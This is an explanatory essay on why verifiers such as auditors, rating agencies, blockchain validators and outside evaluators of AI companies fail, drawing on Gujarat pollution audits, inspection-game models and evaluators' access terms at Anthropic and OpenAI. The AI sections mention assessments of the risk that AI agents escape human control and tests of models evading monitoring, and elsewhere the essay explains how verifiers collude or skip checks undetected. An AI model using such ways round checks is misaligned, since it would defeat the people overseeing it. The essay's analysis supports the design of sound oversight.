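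A compromise is to match papers with experts but limit the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Jecmen and colleagues showed in 2020 that a limit of 50% preserved more than 90% of the quality of the best possible match between reviewers and papers at a past conference. This limit halves the chance that a colluder gets a friend's paper when the assignment would otherwise have been certain, but it doesn't stop a ring with enough members to try repeatedly.

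The assignments must also stay secret, or a claimant can find the chosen verifiers and bribe them. The draw needs protection too, since one of the Ethereum bribery contracts pays validators to bias the random numbers the network uses to assign their duties.

Random assignment does little against the P plus epsilon bribe, because the briber can make a public offer to whoever gets chosen. Secret ballots would help more if voters couldn't prove how they voted, because the briber wouldn't know whom to pay. The system would also have to hide which voters earned the reward P, since that would reveal how they voted.

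### Setting colluders against each other

Organisers can also pay verifiers to expose their partners. Competition authorities do something similar when they waive penalties for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. A verifier's reward must exceed their share of the corrupt deal plus any punishment from the other colluders. The organisers also need evidence that an informer couldn't easily fabricate, or they will encourage false accusations.

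Dong and colleagues worked out a detailed version in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017). They consider a customer who pays two cloud companies to run the same calculation and compares the answers. The companies can cheat by agreeing on a made-up answer, which saves them the cost of the work. Three blockchain contracts are involved:

- The customer's main contract requires a deposit from each company. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation, and a company that cheated loses its deposit, part of which goes to an honest partner. Each company can now profit by secretly giving the right answer while the other cheats.
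- The colluders can respond with a contract of their own, in which each puts down another deposit and loses it by failing to submit the agreed false answer. If this deposit is large enough, cheating becomes the safer choice again.
- The customer therefore offers a secret contract to the first company that reports the deal. The informer still submits the agreed false answer, so it keeps its deposit with the colluders, but it also gives the customer the right one. The customer calls in the third party, the partner loses its deposit, and the informer escapes punishment and collects a reward.

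Suppose each company receives $10 for work that costs it $6, and deposits $50 with the customer. A company earns $4 by doing the work honestly and $10 by cheating successfully. If it does the work and informs on its partner, it earns $4 plus a reward, which the customer can fund from the partner's $50. Any reward above $6 makes informing more profitable than cheating. Since each company knows that the other has the same incentive to inform, neither should risk proposing a deal.

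The method works only if the calculation has one right answer that the third party can reproduce, the third party is honest, and the two companies have different owners, since a single owner would have no partner to betray. Even then, companies that do a lot of other business together may value that business more than the reward for informing, and with only two colluders, the one who loses a deposit can easily guess who informed.

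These conditions suit computer calculations and many factual records that somebody can check later with more effort, but they fit peer review badly because no third party can determine by calculation whether a paper deserves to be published. A conference could still reward a ring member for handing over messages in which reviewers traded favours, since those messages would prove the deal regardless of the papers' quality.

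## Verifiers paid by those they check

Company auditors, credit rating agencies and security assessors usually earn their fees from the client whose claims they check. The client chooses them, gains from a good report and can hire somebody else after a bad one, so a verifier who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe or secret agreement.

### How lenient verifiers win business

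Suppose 100 factories break a pollution limit. Half use strict auditors, who report it, and half use lenient ones, who don't. Each year, every factory that gets a bad report replaces its auditor with one chosen at random, who has an even chance of being lenient. After one year 75 factories have lenient auditors, after two years about 88, and after three about 94. No auditor has changed its behaviour, but the strict ones have lost most of this business and may have to relax their standards or close.

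In Tirole's model of bribery, the factory owner employs the supervisor and can pay the supervisor a reward for reporting bad news. But a regulator or investor who relies on a client-paid verifier often has no contract with the verifier and pays it nothing. If a bad report raises the chance of losing a client by 50 percentage points, and that client's future business is worth $40,000, reporting honestly costs the verifier $20,000 on average. The threat of a fine or a lost licence could outweigh that loss, but only if somebody checks the verifier's work.

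### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the board to disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

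*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost up to about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements, and they didn't need to if they had already agreed on the report's contents with the client.

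The researchers and the board tested a new four-part system in a two-year experiment that included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Central pay: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
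- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their readings. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. They therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violators, a false-accept rate of at least 88%. They reported nearly three-quarters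 of plants as just under the limit, when only 19% were. A reading just under the limit probably attracts less attention than one that looks too good.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

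Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% in their summary. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

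The experiment left some ways to cheat. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got all four parts of the package, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the parts would have needed up to 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few plants per group to detect differences. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, since reporting improved after it began, but other things also changed between the first and second years.

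They argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor take both the fee and a side payment. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win them work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This is plausible, and it fits a study they cite of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. A government that copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't count on getting 80%, or even a quarter of that.

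### Shopping for a credit rating

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower picks the agency. In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model in which borrowers can inflate their ratings even when every agency is honest.

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond independently. Their ratings are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one grade. If the borrower sees all three ratings and publishes only the best, the published rating will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average. For a complicated investment on which the agencies disagree twice as much, it will be 1.7 grades too high. Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. If five verifiers each pass 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, a claimant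 who can try all five has a 41% chance of getting a false claim passed.

Investors who know how many ratings the borrower sought can allow for this, so one remedy is to make borrowers disclose every rating they asked for. Another is to pay the agency upfront, as required by an agreement that the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached in 2008. Agencies would then no longer lose the fee by disappointing the client, though they could still lose the job of rating the client's next bond.

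Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that look for actual bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, investments that bundle many loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake with the company.

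The most useful evidence is that the difference between the agencies grows with the client's importance, which different rating methods wouldn't obviously explain. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate. The Gujarat results are stronger evidence that client payment distorts verdicts, while the ratings studies suggest the problem also exists among large, well-known firms.

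### Reputation and its limits

Defenders of client-paid verification reply that a verifier sells credibility. A rating from an agency that nobody believes is worth nothing to a borrower, so an agency should protect its name by refusing to flatter clients. Suppose that a lenient verdict earns the verifier an extra w, and that with probability p people discover the error and the verifier loses future business worth ρ. Leniency then pays only if

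w > pρ.

If w is $1 million and ρ is $50 million, a 2% chance of discovery is enough to keep the verifier honest.

Both sides of this inequality can change with the economy. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro showed in a 2012 model that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when few borrowers default and investors are more trusting. Competition can worsen the problem by giving borrowers more agencies to try.

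Reputation also keeps verifiers honest only if the party relying on their reports wants the truth and can recognise it. Plants in Gujarat had to file a report whether or not anyone believed it, and the board only glanced at most reports because it considered them useless. Plants quickly learned which auditors were lenient. Auditors therefore benefited from being known among their clients for false reports, and their reputation with the board hardly mattered.

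The people who make a verifier's decisions may also have different interests from the firm whose reputation is at risk. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, so Andersen had far more to lose than to gain by indulging Enron. But Enron was a large part of the careers of the partners who handled its account. Andersen's collapse shows that a verifier can suffer severely from losing its reputation, and that the prospect of this loss may not be enough to prevent misconduct.

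### Certificates for software companies

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a certificate that it handles data securely. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that gathers the evidence for such certificates, and can introduce clients to audit firms. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for a former client, accused Delve of supplying made-up evidence, such as records of board meetings that never took place, and of drafting auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the client. Delve denied misleading anyone and said that it provides templates and organises information, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that clients may use their own auditor.

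LiteLLM held certificates obtained through Delve when attackers published malicious versions of its software that same month. Such certificates mainly cover a company's procedures, and an honest assessor could easily have missed the weakness in LiteLLM's build system. The attack therefore doesn't prove that the certificates were false or that a stricter auditor would have prevented it.

An intermediary that brings in clients can add to an auditor's conflict of interest. An auditor that fails a client normally risks losing only that client. But if most of its work comes through a single company that promises quick certificates, failing one client could put all of that work at risk.

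### Who pays the evaluators of AI companies

AI developers have begun inviting outside evaluators to check their safety claims. The best-known evaluator, METR, is a nonprofit that takes no payment for this work. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR depends on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to do without fees.

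An outside evaluator needs access, which a company can withhold after a bad report, much as a factory can dismiss its auditor. METR describes the effect of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape human control. Because METR needs good relations with these companies, it let each of them withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator that admits all this is more trustworthy than one that doesn't, but readers still can't judge the claims that METR left out.

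Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

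METR's record, however, doesn't look like that of a captive verifier. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. In November, when Anthropic was about to go public, METR concluded that the company's August risk report understated how much its AI development had sped up. This was a weaker test of METR's independence than it may seem, since investors might welcome faster progress. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

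Anthropic also pays an evaluator. In September 2026 it chose Accenture, a consulting company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither is available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among evaluators' needs, including freedom from financial or operational dependence on the company. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but that may not keep it independent, since Arthur Andersen was also big enough to survive losing a client.

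### Access and redaction at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. In the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

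On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI, about which Apollo has published the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
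|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions about particular models and tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope, including the internal messaging system |
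| Company's control over reports | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories | It can redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right of reply | METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over which evidence Apollo may use. An employee's account of a concealed problem is most valuable when no document records the problem.

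The scope of an evaluation matters as much as the evaluator's access, because an evaluator can honestly answer the question it agreed to while the people relying on it are worried about a different one. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one very large training run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

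Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, on why private conversations with staff matter: "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

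METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than any evaluator has at OpenAI, but Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. This requirement was normal until recently. METR (2025) had to submit its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss model to OpenAI for approval.

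Both companies still choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### What laws require

Most of these evaluations are voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations. The companies still negotiate the terms with each evaluator. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

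The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, which would at least let readers tell a thorough evaluation from a brief one.

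Where laws require audits, the client usually still picks the auditor. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the software's seller, but someone with a stake in the result can still hire and pay the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for annual audits. It forbids fees that depend on the result and doesn't let a platform keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but they still misreported, probably because an auditor who had to leave one plant could take a reputation for leniency to the next.

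### A Gujarat system for AI

A central fund is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Governments could charge each AI developer a levy and let an independent body pay the evaluators, which would fit Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding. METR already works without fees, so it would gain more from a legal right of access that didn't depend on what its last report said.

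Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms, because only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave fewer evaluators to choose from. A public body could still assign evaluators by judgement instead of by lot, as long as the developer had no veto.

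Back-checks might work better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a stored copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can repeat a sample of the first team's tests on the same system. Large differences would reveal careless or biased testing. The method suits measurements, such as how often a model tries to evade monitoring in a fixed set of tests, much better than overall judgements about risk, because two honest teams can disagree about those judgements and no later measurement can show which was right.

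An evaluator could earn a bonus when a second team reproduces its results, but a bonus for every danger it reports would tempt it to exaggerate. Auditors in Gujarat were paid more when their pollution readings were close to those from a repeat check, so overstating pollution also lowered their pay.

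## Verifiers who skip the work

The verifier's dilemma arises when nearly all claims are true. A verifier who approves everything is then nearly always right, while checking costs money and rarely finds a false claim. Verifiers therefore have a reason to stop checking, and once they stop, false claims become profitable. In Gujarat, by contrast, many plants broke the pollution limits, so an auditor who approved every plant without measuring would often have been wrong.

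Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues named the verifier's dilemma in their 2015 paper on Ethereum, *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. At the time, Ethereum's miners competed to add the next block of transactions and collect a reward. As *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains, a miner who stopped to check a rival's block earned nothing for doing so and fell behind in the race. Skipping the check, however, meant risking building on an invalid block. According to *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025), Luu's team showed that attackers could exploit either choice, by wasting the computing power of miners who checked or by getting wrong results past those who didn't.

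### Bitcoin's invalid blocks

Bitcoin's miners face the same choice, and in July 2015 some of them lost money by skipping the check. A stricter rule on signature format took effect early on 4 July, after miners had signalled support for it in 95% of recent blocks. A small miner who hadn't upgraded soon produced a block that broke the rule. The other miners should have rejected it, but those with about half of the network's computing power weren't fully checking blocks, although they had said they would enforce the rule.

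The invalid branch grew to six blocks between 02:10 and 03:50. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, two large mining pools, F2Pool and AntPool, made the last five, none of which contained customers' payments. A miner who hasn't read the previous block can't tell which payments it already includes, so an empty block is the safe choice. Another invalid branch, of three blocks, followed on the evening of 5 July. Miners who checked properly rejected all nine blocks, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income. Some wallets relied on miners' checks, so they could show unconfirmed payments as confirmed.

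The miners had skipped the check to save time. Waiting for a new block takes only seconds or tens of seconds, but Todd (2015), a Bitcoin developer, wrote during the first incident that this was "a big deal for profitability" because profit margins were so low. He later described in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* (2015) how F2Pool and AntPool avoided the wait by connecting anonymously to rival pools and seeing which block those pools were telling their machines to build on. A pool that faked this information would waste its own computing power, so the information was good evidence of what the rival believed, but it didn't show that anyone had checked the block.

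Wilcox (2015), who had started that discussion, pointed out that nobody can see how many miners are skipping the check until an invalid block appears. A dishonest miner could publish an invalid block on purpose, giving up one reward to make careless rivals waste their effort on a worthless branch. Another participant, Tier Nolan, replied that starting early is safe if miners abandon any block they haven't received and checked within about a minute, and that the average loss is small while invalid blocks are rare. Wilcox answered that they won't stay rare if everyone reasons this way. Nolan's time limit would still have helped, since the first invalid branch kept growing for 100 minutes.

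### The inspection game

Economists model this problem as an inspection game, which in its simplest form has one verifier and one claimant. Checking a claim costs the verifier C, and catching a false one earns the verifier R. A false claim earns the claimant G if the verifier doesn't check it and costs the claimant L if the verifier does.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the verifier always checks, the claimant stops cheating, which makes checking a waste of money. If the verifier then stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

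Let x be the share of claims that are false and y the chance that the verifier checks. Checking earns xR − C on average and not checking earns nothing, so the verifier is indifferent when

x = C/R.

A false claim earns (1 − y)G − yL on average, so the claimant is indifferent when

y = G/(G + L).

If checking a claim costs $10 and catching a false one pays $1,000, 1% of claims are false, because that is the rate at which checking breaks even. At a lower rate, checking loses money, so the verifier stops and fraud increases. If the rate rises above 1%, checking is profitable, so the verifier checks everything and fraud no longer pays.

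The penalty L does not appear in the formula for fraud. A harsher penalty makes cheating less attractive at first, but the verifier then finds less fraud and so checks less, until cheating is as attractive as before. The table shows the effect when G is $1,000.

| Penalty L | Chance of checking | Share of claims that are false | False claims that get through, per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
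| $1,000 | 50% | 1% | 500 |
| $9,000 | 10% | 1% | 900 |
| $99,000 | 1% | 1% | 990 |

Harsher penalties therefore leave the fraud rate unchanged and let more false claims through. To reduce fraud, the relying party has to make checking cheaper or pay more for each false claim caught. Doubling R to $2,000 would halve the share of claims that are false.

The reward has a limit, because if R is larger than L, a claimant can profit by submitting false claims and reporting them from a second account. Even when the two are equal, according to *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025), a cheat who fears discovery can avoid any loss in the same way. Some blockchain systems therefore destroy part of the cheat's deposit. Harsher penalties can help indirectly, because a larger deposit can fund a larger reward.

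### Whether people behave this way

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction about penalties in a laboratory experiment with 196 people. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Stealing earned 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the rest. An inspection cost 5 points, and catching a thief earned 10. In theory, people should have stolen half the time under either penalty, and the inspection rate should have fallen from 83% to 20% when the penalty rose.

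In practice, the harsher penalty reduced both theft and inspections, and inspections fell less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter crime because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes. But each person played only 15 rounds at each penalty level and saw only the choices of the people they met, so they had little chance to learn. A company that decides thousands of times whether to run a check may behave more as the theory predicts.

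*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. High penalties and penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime were both good at eliminating crime, while medium penalties were the least effective. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. In these simulations, nobody tries a strategy that everyone has abandoned, so crime can't return once it has died out. Real claimants can always try cheating again, so the simulations are weak evidence that penalties can keep fraud away.

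Rewards for catches can't eliminate fraud either. If only one claim in a million were false and each check cost $10, a verifier would need a $10 million reward per catch to break even. *It Takes Two* (2024) states more generally that as the share of false claims approaches zero, no fixed reward covers the cost of checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which the claimant never cheats and the verifiers always check. If the claimant never cheats, the right report is always "success", and a verifier can send that without checking.

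### Why more verifiers can mean less checking

In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) extend the game to several verifiers. They study optimistic rollups, services that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results there. A result takes effect unless somebody proves it wrong during a challenge period, usually seven days. One honest validator is enough to stop a false result, but adding validators does not necessarily make the system safer.

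Their model again has no equilibrium in which everyone makes a fixed choice. A party that posts a false result steals U if nobody checks and loses a deposit R if somebody does. It is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the chance that nobody checks is R/(R + U), regardless of the number of validators. As validators are added, each one therefore checks less often. Validators who catch the same false result also share the reward, so with more validators, false results must be more common before checking is worthwhile.

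In their example, checking costs $1, the rollup holds $1 billion and the deposit is $1 million. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Validators | Chance that each one checks | False results per billion | Average spending on checks per result | Average theft per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 910 | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1,900 | $1.94 | $1.90 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 3,300 | $3.29 | $3.30 |
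| 12 | 43.7% | 5,300 | $5.24 | $5.30 |

Twelve validators together spend five times as much on checking as one does, yet the average loss to theft is nearly six times as large. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend using the smallest feasible number. One may be too few, because every false result gets through if that validator goes offline. If two of twelve go offline, the chance that nobody checks rises only from about 0.1% to 0.3%. The model assumes that the party posting results doesn't control any validators. The KelpDAO theft showed the danger of relying on a single verifier that attackers can deceive.

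Liu and Zeng let validators behave differently and found that some may never check. With two validators, it can be stable for one to do all the checking and the other none. Attacks are then rarer than when both check some of the time, because the active validator doesn't have to share the reward. In general, losses were lower when fewer validators shared the checking, which fits Mamageishvili and Felten's result.

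Yet Liu and Zeng recommend having more validators. In their model, a validator who approves a false result pays a fine if another validator exposes it, which is more likely when there are more validators. A large enough fine can outweigh the effect of splitting the reward, so the best number of validators depends on the size of the fine. Neither paper tested its advice on real validators.

Both models may also be too pessimistic, because some people check for reasons other than the reward. Frequent users of a rollup want to know their own money is safe. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because the main rollups didn't let outsiders post results.

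### Planted false claims

A relying party can plant false claims so that verifiers have something to find even when nobody cheats. If a check costs $10 and a catch pays $1,000, a verifier who checks every claim breaks even when 1% of claims are planted, and profits when slightly more are. This gives verifiers a reason to check everything, so real cheats can no longer count on them skipping the work.

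The relying party has to pay for this work. If 1% of claims are planted, the rewards average $10 a claim, which equals the cost of checking. Adding a $9,000 fine for approving a planted claim would cut the share that must be planted to 0.1%, but the rewards would then average only $1 a claim. Verifiers would quit unless the relying party also paid them a regular fee of $9 a claim.

Planted claims also reveal which verifiers skip the work. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for panels that audit the reasoning of AI models, notes that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct. An auditor who approves every step is therefore right 70% to 85% of the time without checking anything, but would miss every planted error.

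Verifiers can game the method if they can tell which claims are planted. Landis points out that if only certain participants plant mistakes, such as those run by the foundation behind a blockchain, verifiers might check only those participants' claims. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking AI models that run on strangers' computers, tries to prevent this by making tests and real tasks look identical. That hides the source of a planted claim, but the errors may still follow a pattern. If every planted error in a set of accounts is a wrong total, a verifier can get a perfect score just by adding up the columns. The person who chooses the planted claims could also sell verifiers the list.

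A planted claim can do damage if nobody catches it, so the relying party must be able to withdraw it before anyone acts on it. Withdrawing a test answer in AI training is easy, but withdrawing a malicious software package is harder. In a rollup, each planted result would also delay genuine transactions.

### Random attention tests

A relying party can avoid planting false claims by asking verifiers for something they could know only by doing the work. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the validator hashes the correct result together with a secret number. If the hash is below a certain limit, the validator must post a short message; otherwise it must stay silent. A validator who hasn't worked out the result can't tell which to do and pays a fine for getting it wrong. If 1% of results require a message and checking costs $1, a payment of about $100 per message, plus the cost of posting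 it, covers the work.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) relies on fines alone. A rollup summarises its records by hashing them in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. The party posting a result publishes only this final hash. Occasionally, a program on the main blockchain picks a random validator, who must submit the two hashes that produced the final one. A validator who has processed the transactions knows these two hashes, and one who can't submit them in time pays a fine.

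Let c be the cost of checking one result, t the share of results that trigger a test, F the fine and N the number of validators. Checking pays when

c ≤ tF/N.

Lee assumes that a validator's computer costs $600 a month and that a result appears every ten minutes, so checking one result costs about 14 cents. With ten validators and a $500 fine, about 0.28% of results must trigger a test. That is 12 tests a month, or 1.2 for each validator, so a lazy validator would lose an average of $600 a month in fines, which equals the cost of the computer. With 100 validators, the tests would have to be ten times as frequent.

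The party posting results might manipulate the random draw so that no test accompanies a false result. Lee argues that this wouldn't help, because validators who expect tests on honest results will be checking anyway. But if validators can wait for a test before doing any work, they can ignore any result that doesn't trigger one, including false ones. The deadline for answering a test must therefore be too short for an idle validator to catch up.

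Validators could also get the answer from someone else. The party posting the result already knows both hashes and could send them to a friendly validator. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, each validator has a different secret, so copying another validator's response doesn't work. But one validator could still do the calculation and tell the others the result.

### Proofs of diligence

A system can require verifiers to prove their work before they are paid, instead of testing them occasionally. Sheng, Rana and colleagues built such a system for rollups at the company Witness Chain and describe it in *Proof of Diligence* (2024). Its verifiers, called watchtowers, rerun all the transactions and hash a detailed record of the intermediate steps. Nobody publishes this hash in advance, so a watchtower has to do the work to find it. The watchtower then combines the hash with its own secret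 key to produce a lottery number, and a low enough number wins a bounty. If the work costs $1 and one number in 100 wins, the bounty must be more than $100 for a watchtower to profit on average.

Other watchtowers can check a winner's proof against their own calculations and earn a reward for exposing a fake. If everyone acts alone, doing the work is the best choice whatever the others do. Sheng and colleagues ran the system on a test network with ten operators on three continents.

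The system becomes much weaker if the watchtowers collude. They can agree on the same made-up hash and enforce the deal with deposits, like the two cloud companies that Dong's team considered. Their proofs then match, and they collect bounties without doing any work. This works only if every watchtower joins, since a single outsider could expose the fake and collect the reward.

One watchtower can also do the work and sell the hash to the others for less than the work would cost them. This arrangement is unstable because, if all the others buy, the seller can skip the work and make up a hash without anyone noticing. *VeriLLM* makes verifiers commit to their calculations before they learn which parts they must reveal. This catches a verifier who has no calculations to commit to, but may not catch one who has privately bought the full calculation.

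Like Dong's team, Sheng and colleagues add a secret reward for any watchtower that reports a deal. The reward should work better with ten watchtowers than with two companies, because the others can't easily work out which one informed. If none of them informs, ten valid proofs may come from a single calculation, and an error in it would get past all ten watchtowers.

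## How people change once a check exists

Even an honest, careful verifier can leave people no safer, because those around it may respond by taking less care. The break-even formula covers one such response, where the relying party catches a smaller share v′ of the false claims that reach it. If a verifier passes 40% of false claims, a relying party that used to catch 80% would have to catch less than 50% of those it passes before the layer did harm.

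Claimants can also respond, by making more mistakes or by submitting claims they would once have held back. If they submit m times as many false claims as before and the verifier passes a share p of them, the layer does harm when

mp(1 − v′) > 1 − v.

Hospital patients usually can't check their own doses, so a second nurse's check doesn't lead them to catch fewer errors. The check does harm only if the first nurse starts making so many more errors that more of them reach the patient than before. If the check stops half of all errors, the first nurse would have to make more than twice as many.

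### More guards at nuclear sites

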